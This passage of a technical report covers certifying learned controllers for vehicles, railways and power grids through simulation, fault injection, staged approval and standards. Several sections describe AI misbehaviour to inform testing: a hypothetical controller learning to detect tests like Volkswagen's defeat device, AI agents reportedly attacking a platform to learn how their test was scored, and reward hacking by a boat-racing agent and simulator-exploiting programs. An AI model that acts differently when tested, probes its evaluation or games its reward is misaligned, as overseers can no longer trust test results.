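The replica shows that a hardware rig could have exposed the weakness before the line opened. Tests of normal restarts alone would have found nothing wrong. Testers would have had to damage the database or stop the thread on purpose, which engineers call fault injection, and then compare the display with the limits that trains actually received.

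The same weakness can affect a learned controller with a runtime safety filter. If both get the grid's voltages from the same program and that program stops updating, the filter will approve commands based on old voltages. Testers therefore need to freeze or corrupt the shared data and check whether the filter detects the fault. The filter also needs at least one measurement that reaches it by a separate route.

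### Volkswagen's test detector

Laboratories measure a car's exhaust emissions by putting the car's driven wheels on rollers while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds. This procedure makes results repeatable, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's engineers cheated by programming diesel cars to detect the test and control their emissions properly during it, but much less effectively on the road.

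In its 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect a test. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) examined the engine software itself in *How They Did It* and found that it compared the distance driven with the time since the engine started. A car following the European test then in use would have covered about 3 km after 585 seconds, so a car that had covered 5 km by then could not have been following it.

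When the software detected a test, it used settings that kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limit. Otherwise it used settings that, according to the EPA, raised them to between 10 and 40 times that limit, depending on how the car was driven. The EPA's notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) describe the work in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They tested three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, on ordinary roads and compared their emissions with a limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

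| Car | On the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below, except on hilly rural roads |

Both Volkswagens met the limit on the rollers. The BMW's results made it less likely that the equipment or diesel engines in general were to blame, but the measurements didn't show why the Volkswagens were so much worse.

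Finding the reason took more than a year. Volkswagen blamed the results on technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found only a limited improvement. After regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had built a detector into the cars.

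People wrote Volkswagen's detector deliberately, but a learned controller could develop one without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train an engine controller on both the rollers and the road. They reward low fuel use in both settings but can measure and penalize nitrogen oxides only on the rollers. The controller then scores best if it distinguishes the two settings and ignores nitrogen oxides on the road. It could use any signal that differs between them, such as a steering wheel that never moves. Contag and colleagues found Volkswagen's detector by reading code, but a neural network's weights are much harder to interpret.

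Testers can make it harder for a car's software to recognize a test by varying the speed sequence and moving the steering wheel. Measuring on the road is better still, and the European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017.

Some AI agents have gone further and sought information about their own tests. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR (August 2026) investigated the attack and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

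### Controllers that exploited the simulator

Trial-and-error training can exploit a simulator's mistakes without any sign of intent, as when the indoor robots learned to slide along simulated walls. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a more extreme example from a 1990s aircraft-braking experiment.

The Swedish researcher Robert Feldt wanted software to control the brakes on a cable that catches landing aircraft. His computer generated many candidate programs, tested them in a simulator and made new variants of the best ones. The programs soon produced almost perfect results, even for heavy bombers. Feldt became suspicious and found that they were braking so hard that the force was too large for the simulator to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no strain on the aircraft or its pilot.

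A 16-bit number, for example, can hold values from 0 to 65,535, so adding 1 to 65,535 gives 0. A conventional controller would rarely cause this overflow, because its designer would have no reason to make it brake so violently. But a program selected for its score can brake that hard because the overflow gives the best score available.

A simple calculation could have exposed the error. A 20-tonne aircraft landing at 70 m/s has 49 megajoules of kinetic energy. Stopping it within 100 m takes an average force of 490 kilonewtons from the cable, so a simulated force of almost zero must be wrong. Testers can make similar checks of a learned grid controller, for example by confirming that the power fed into the network equals the power used plus the losses.

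Making a simulator more realistic doesn't help when the problem is how the test is scored. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Testers who checked whether the boat finished would have noticed the problem immediately.

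Controllers can also fail on a real vehicle without exploiting anything so obvious. In *Simulation to Scaled City* (2019), Jang, Vinitsky and colleagues trained two versions of a controller to help groups of cars merge smoothly at a roundabout, one with random errors added to its measurements and commands and one without. Both versions learned to merge smoothly in simulation.

The team then ran both versions, without further training, on small robotic cars in a 1:25 scale model of a city. The version trained without random errors caused severe slowdowns and only occasionally managed the merge acceptably. The version trained with them managed it consistently, cutting the average travel time by 5% and the longest by 22%. Little in the ordinary simulation results suggested that one version would fail. The team could have looked for the difference with little extra effort by adding the same random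 errors to the final simulated test.

No published accident investigation appears to describe a road or rail crash in which a learned controller had exploited a simulator flaw. One likely reason is that such controllers often fail in their first trial on real equipment. Another is that companies seldom publish failures from their own simulators, so the known examples come mostly from research.

### Waymo's freeway closures

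Waymo's recalls in 2026 show how little the public learns about a company's tests. In June, Waymo recalled nearly its entire fleet because some cars had driven into closed roadworks on freeways. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026) reported at least 13 cases. Some cars had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026) reported that Waymo stopped its freeway service and prepared a software update.

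The problem returned in the autumn. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars separately drove into closed roadworks near Burlingame, California, and that another tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

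Waymo then issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where a person directs traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries into closed lanes. The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871 vehicles, which may be the figure from the June recall.

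The public accounts don't include what Waymo's simulations had predicted. Waymo may not have simulated these closures, its simulated cones and signs may have been easier to recognise than real ones, or the simulated cars may have failed too rarely for anyone to notice. The accounts also don't make clear whether the fault was in a neural network or in conventional code.

The number of closures the cars handled correctly is not public either. If the 13 cases in June came from 13,000 encounters with closures, the failure rate was one in 1,000. A test with 300 independent simulated closures would have had a 74% chance of showing no failures.

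Waymo's crash record could not have revealed that its cars were entering closed lanes, because a car that does so without hitting anything adds crash-free miles to the record, even if workers were standing a little further on. The company's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways.

In Hong Kong and Wales, outside investigators had access to the software's documents and test records, and the manufacturers helped them reproduce the failures. A US recall normally doesn't involve such an investigation. The company has to describe the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy, but it doesn't have to publish what its simulator had predicted.

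## What a certifier can accept

Road, rail and grid approvers ask for different evidence. Road authorities examine the carmaker's simulator, tests and safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use). Rail assessors mostly check how engineers developed the software. On the grid, laboratories certify inverters, but nobody appears to certify the AI tools in control rooms.

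### The EU's credibility assessment

Carmakers can get EU approval for fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that drive within a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. These vehicles must not pose an "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations.

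If the manufacturer uses simulation results as evidence, it also has to show that the simulator is accurate enough for that purpose. This is called a credibility assessment. The manufacturer collects the evidence in a "simulation handbook", which covers these items:

| Item | What the manufacturer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Releases | The changes in each release, a stored copy of every version that produced approval data, and a way to trace each result to its version |
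| People | How it trains the teams that validate and use the simulator, and why it trusts any outside suppliers |
| Input data | The measurements behind the models, how well they cover the simulated functions, and how engineers fitted the models to them |
| Output data | Results that reflect the operating domain and, for models with random elements, their variance and a way to rerun a case exactly |
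| Assumptions and scope | What the models leave out, and why the permitted difference from reality is acceptable for the test |
| Criticality | How much harm a simulator error could cause, and how strongly the results influence the driving system |
| Verification | Checks for coding faults, estimates of numerical error, and an analysis of which inputs affect the results most |
| Validation | Comparisons with real measurements, with metrics and thresholds |
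| Uncertainty | Errors from the inputs, the parameter values and the model's structure, carried through to the final result |

The criticality item determines whether a model needs the full assessment, needs it only if the assessor asks, or doesn't need it at all.

Uncertainty can change a test result. In the van scenario, a car at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² stops a metre short of the pedestrian. Suppose the reaction time is uncertain by 0.05 seconds and the braking rate by 0.5 m/s². With the slowest reaction and weakest braking in those ranges, the car needs 1.5 m more to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h. The manufacturer has to allow a safety margin for this, for example by passing a simulated run only if the car stops at least 1.5 m short of the pedestrian.

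The main weakness is that the manufacturer supplies nearly all the evidence and proposes the accuracy thresholds. The authority must assess the documents, but physical tests of the simulator are optional. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises this reliance on self-reported information, especially when outside suppliers provide the models. In NERC's grid audit, for example, an owner's documents could agree with each other without matching the equipment.

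Two provisions are also hard to apply. One forbids the authority to "substitute its judgment" on the team's expertise "with that of the manufacturer", which could mean either that the authority must not overrule the manufacturer or that it must not simply agree with it. The other requires enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform the same way outside the validated range, which no finite set of comparisons can prove.

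The regulation does not allow approval based on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests that fit the operating domain, and it chooses the test parameters. Track tests include vehicles cutting in and a pedestrian crossing the road at 5 km/h. Road tests include roadworks marked by signs and cones, and stops ordered by an officer.

Those two road tests resemble the situations behind Waymo's recalls, but a few runs would reveal only frequent failures. A car that mishandled one roadworks site in 1,000 would have a 99% chance of passing ten such tests.

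### UN Regulation No. 185

In June 2026, the vehicle-rules forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) voted for two parallel sets of rules on automated driving. One of these, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, already formally exists. UNECE's *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026) records a consensus vote for it on 24 June, with three abstentions. Participating countries must now decide how to bring it into their own law.

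UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, was still a draft in early December 2026. The UN (2026) notified those countries of it on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it becomes a regulation and enters into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that entry into force would take about a month, which doesn't match the formal notice.

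The new regulation prescribes fewer tests than the EU's. A co-chair of the drafting group explains in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Authorities audit the safety management, and manufacturers must show that their simulators, track tests and road tests are credible. UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), which became part of the global technical regulation, also requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

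Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the provisions on how much of the operating domain the tests must cover. The manufacturer must explain its method, metrics and targets for "reasonable" coverage, and assessors judge the simulated, track and road tests together. Road tests therefore count towards coverage, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence. But a manufacturer that reports a large mileage must also show which conditions it included.

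"Reasonable" is open to interpretation. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) discusses a similar problem in an older UN regulation, under which a car must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The regulation gives no metric for this, so the manufacturer has to provide quantitative evidence, for example by showing that its system can handle every scenario a human driver can.

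The assessor can also run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. According to the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), these may take place inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain, and may be virtual if the simulator is suitable. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, a virtual test can reveal a dangerous scenario that the manufacturer left out, but not an error in the simulator.

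*Confirmatory testing/approval of manufacturer's scenarios* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE, describes the purpose of confirmatory testing as checking that the manufacturer's tests are accurate. This favours physically repeating some of those tests, much as Euro NCAP does. The guidance that should settle such points will be considered for adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the regulation could be in force before its guidance is ready.

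Manufacturers will also have to monitor their cars and report serious events. Under existing EU rules, they must report safety-critical events immediately. They have a month to report any case in which the system drove outside its operating domain and needs a remedy. Every year, they must also show that the cars perform as the pre-approval assessment predicted. If these rules had applied to Waymo, it might have had to report when its cars entered closed lanes, even without a collision, provided that closed lanes were outside the operating domain.

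The drafters are still working out how the rules should apply to learned systems. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an October 2026 paper in which Japan raises the problem of end-to-end driving systems, whose behaviour is hard to reproduce and whose crashes are hard to explain. In another paper, the UK lists places where No. 185 has a requirement without a matching assessment, or the reverse.

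The United States voted for the global technical regulation, but manufacturers there certify their own cars, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve models before sale. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may cover safety cases, roadworks and testing.

### How railways approve software

After the Cambrian failure, the manufacturer added memory that keeps temporary speed restrictions when the computer restarts. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, has used the rebuilt system since May 2022, and tests showed that the 2017 failure could not recur. But the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, wrote to RAIB in March 2024 that Network Rail's tests "did not form a significant part of the claim for system integrity". It explained that conventional testing can't fully guarantee what software will do.

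The new function has to meet the strictest safety level, which allows a failure rate far too low to demonstrate by testing alone. The safety claim rests instead on compliance with the European standards EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, and a certification body checked that compliance.

EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, and the general industrial standard IEC 61508 work in much the same way. Engineers write requirements, derive a design from them, write code for each part of the design and check every step. Higher safety levels require stricter methods and more independent checkers. The idea is that faults in conventional software begin as human mistakes, so careful checks at each step should leave few faults.

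This evidence is indirect and can be wrong. The process for the original Cambrian software looked complete on paper, but the test assigned to a key safety requirement could not have shown that the software met it.

Learned software fits these standards badly. In the small neural network with 10 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 4,800 weights, for example, a reviewer can't trace a requirement such as "absorb reactive power above 104% of nominal voltage" to particular weights, because training adjusted all of them together.

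Code coverage, another common measure, is almost meaningless for this network. In a conventional program, testers check that every line and branch has run. The program that runs this network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, so one test executes nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on which of its 128 units are active, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, combinations. Many of these are impossible, but nobody can list the ones that could occur.

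IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a method of correcting faults, and recommends against this use at all but the lowest safety level. Newer documents are meant to fill this gap. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their role in safety and by how far existing standards can handle the technology. It also describes designs in which conventional software supervises the AI. The same standards committee wants to turn these ideas into requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, with guidance and examples. ISO/PAS 8800 covers similar topics for cars.

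When a controller has no readable code, these documents give an assessor other things to check, such as whether the training data included frozen sensor readings. They don't show how to derive a failure rate from a well-run training process. A railway dispatching agent whose commands pass through an interlocking largely avoids this problem, because the assessor can apply the conventional standards to the interlocking.

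### Who approves AI on the grid

NERC certifies the people who operate North America's high-voltage grids and the organisations they work for, but it doesn't certify AI tools that advise them. Its standard TOP-010 requires transmission operators to have a procedure for judging the quality of their real-time analysis. The procedure would cover analysis from a learned power-flow program, but no outside body has to test the program before operators use it.

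The cybersecurity standard CIP-010 requires operators to track the software in important control systems and, for the most critical ones, to test changes before installing them. Those tests check whether the security controls still work, so a retrained agent that makes worse decisions could pass.

Inverters need certification in many places. American laboratories test them against UL 1741 and IEEE 1547.1, for example by applying a series of voltages and comparing the inverter's response with a required curve. The certificate doesn't cover commands that a learned controller sends to the inverter from outside. If the controller instead runs inside the inverter and replaces the curve, the laboratory has nothing to compare the inverter's output with.

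Reliability standards such as PRC-029 are easier to apply to a learned controller, because they specify how a plant must perform during a disturbance, whatever software controls it. The difficulty is showing beforehand that the plant will comply, which depends on the same models that failed to predict the Texas trips.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule for grid AI. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in the management or operation of the electricity supply. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight, and test for accuracy and robustness. A program that disconnects lines to prevent damage probably qualifies as high-risk, the voltage controller is a borderline case, and a program that summarises alarms may not qualify.

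Even for a high-risk grid system, the provider normally does the assessment itself. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A tool on sale today may therefore not have gone through the process. Most of the duties don't apply directly to AI in cars and trains, but the EU is supposed to take them into account when it writes the rules for those sectors.

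### How much weight simulation can bear

Engineers and regulators disagree about how much of a safety claim can rest on simulation. Some would accept validated simulation for most of it, arguing that no other method covers enough cases. Engineers can't stage thousands of near-collisions on a test track or keep short-circuiting transmission lines. Paired tests can measure the simulator's error, and the manufacturer can add a margin for it. The Hong Kong collision supports this view, because the simulator reproduced the failure once someone ran the right case.

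The Texas solar plants are the best counterexample. A model can match the usual gentle field tests and still be wrong about serious faults, and running it more times doesn't correct the error. Simulation can support a strong claim about conditions in which it has been compared with the real plant, but on the grid these rarely include serious faults.

A stricter view is that simulation can only find faults. A simulated failure gives engineers something specific to check on the real system, but a controller may pass only because the model omits something, such as the late detection behind Apollo's collision with the dummy.

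But a pass is worth something. Suppose that before the tests there is a 20% chance that the controller has a serious fault, and that the simulator would reveal such a fault 60% of the time. (These figures are invented.) After a pass, the chance of a fault is

0.2 × 0.4/(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9%.

Passing the simulator tests has roughly halved the risk. Repeating the same tests doesn't lower it further, because the simulator can't reveal the remaining faults. A certifier who ignored all passes would have to rely on the development process, which also missed a dangerous fault in Wales. Failures in simulation also need checking, because some of Apollo's did not occur on the track.

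The third approach is to verify a simple safeguard and treat the learned controller as untrusted. Its best argument is that it can split an untestable claim into two that engineers can test. Suppose the target is one dangerous event per 100 million hours, the controller sends a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the safeguard misses one such command in 100,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the combined rate is

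10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which meets the target. By the rule of three, showing the controller's rate takes 3,000 clean hours and showing the safeguard's takes 300,000 blocked commands. At ten seconds per command, one rig could do the second test in 35 days. The injected commands would have to resemble those the controller would actually send.

According to the regulator's letter, Britain's high-speed line to the Channel Tunnel has switch panels about every 14 km. Staff can set a speed restriction on a panel and padlock it. The panel is wired straight to the interlocking, so restarting a computer doesn't erase the restriction.

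The calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both parts. If 1% of the controller's dangerous commands come from bad data that also misleads the safeguard, the rate rises to about one in 100,000 hours, 1,000 times the target. The shared software thread in Wales had this kind of effect.

A safeguard also needs a safe action to take, and the Grid2Op filter had none once a line was overloaded. In Texas, the inverters' own protection caused much of the trouble. Shutting down may have been safe for each inverter, but it harmed the grid when so many did so at once.

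The safeguard approach is the most convincing of the three where a harmless fallback exists, as it does for the solar plant's voltage controller. Simulation is still necessary to measure how well the learned controller works and how often the safeguard has to intervene. Obstacle detection on an open railway line has no simple safeguard, so the certifier has to judge the learned system itself.

### Approval in stages

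A certifier can approve limited use first. The EU has so far limited most fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* prepared for the approval of unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, which is limited to 30 km/h. The extra tests include placing an object behind a bend or on a ramp. The object is the size of the smallest road user the manufacturer says the car can detect, so the authority needs to check that this size is small enough to represent a toddler.

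After shadow mode, a grid operator could similarly let the voltage controller issue commands between −10 and +10 kvar, then widen the range after a set period without problems. Trouble-free hours in the narrow range provide little evidence about larger commands, so the count of hours should restart after each widening. A short stage can also miss a serious fault. A controller that fails once every 500 hours on average has a 24% chance of running for a 720-hour month without failing.

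Frequent retraining limits the evidence in the same way. If the developer installs new weights every month, no version has more than 720 hours of service. Even if a version runs that long without failing, by the rule of three its failure rate could be as high as one in 240 hours, however many years the series of controllers has run. Hours from earlier versions count only if the developer can show that the new version behaves like the old one. Comparing their outputs on recorded voltages provides some evidence of this, but only from an open-loop test.

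The certifier should therefore agree with the developer beforehand on what to repeat after each kind of change:

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Any decision | All closed-loop scenarios, including withheld ones, then a limited live stage |
| New chip or number format | Rounding and timing | HIL test with the final network on the final device |
| New inverter firmware or settings | Response to faults, protective shutdowns | PHIL test with voltage dips and phase jumps; check of the settings on site |
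| New solar plant or cable on the feeder | How the voltage responds to reactive power | Model update, comparison with new measurements, affected scenarios |
| New simulator version | Whether earlier passes still hold | Paired tests and a sample of earlier scenarios |
| Changed safeguard or sensor | Whether the safeguard blocks bad commands | Fault injection, including frozen and corrupted readings |

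Carmakers have an interest in avoiding a new approval for every update. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Dutch proposal from October 2026 under which authorities would regulate how a company manages its data, training, tests and model changes, instead of approving each new model. This would be practical for cars that get frequent updates, but it would apply the rail approach to software it suits poorly. The scheme would be much safer if each new model also had to pass scenarios that the company had never seen.

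Under the AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning in service, however, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. For the voltage controller, the provider could plan for small adjustments to the response within fixed limits, but it could hardly plan for whatever a neural network might learn later.

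### An evidence checklist for the voltage controller

No authority currently certifies a controller like this one, so the distribution company that runs the feeder would probably have to decide. It could ask for the following:

| Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | The feeder, switching arrangement, solar plants, firmware and settings that the claim covers, and a tested handover to the fixed curve outside them |
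| Feeder model | A comparison with measurements from this feeder, including sunny days with low demand, against tolerances set beforehand |
| Second simulator | Results from a model that the developers didn't use for training |
| Scenarios | Written pass criteria, and results for scenarios that the distribution company chose and kept secret |
| Controller device | A HIL test of the final network on the final chip, with its longest response time |
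| Inverter | A PHIL test with the site's firmware and settings, and proof that the rig itself was stable |
| Safeguard | Tests showing that it enforces P² + Q² ≤ S² and switches to the fixed curve when the voltage reading freezes, using a separate measurement |
| Failure rate | The number of independent tests and the resulting 3/n limit, with simulated and live hours counted separately |
| Live stages | Limits for each stage, and the events that would end it |
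| Changes | A record of the weights, firmware, feeder and simulator versions, and a person responsible for ordering new tests |

Suppose the controller meets all of these and then runs for 3,000 hours on the live feeder, limited to ±20 kvar, without causing an overvoltage. If the hours were independent, the company could accept, with 95% confidence, that this version causes fewer than one overvoltage per 1,000 hours on this feeder within those limits. Consecutive sunny afternoons are not independent, so the test would support a weaker claim than that. The company would have to repeat some of the tests before applying the result to another feeder, or to this one after a neighbour's inverter gets new firmware.
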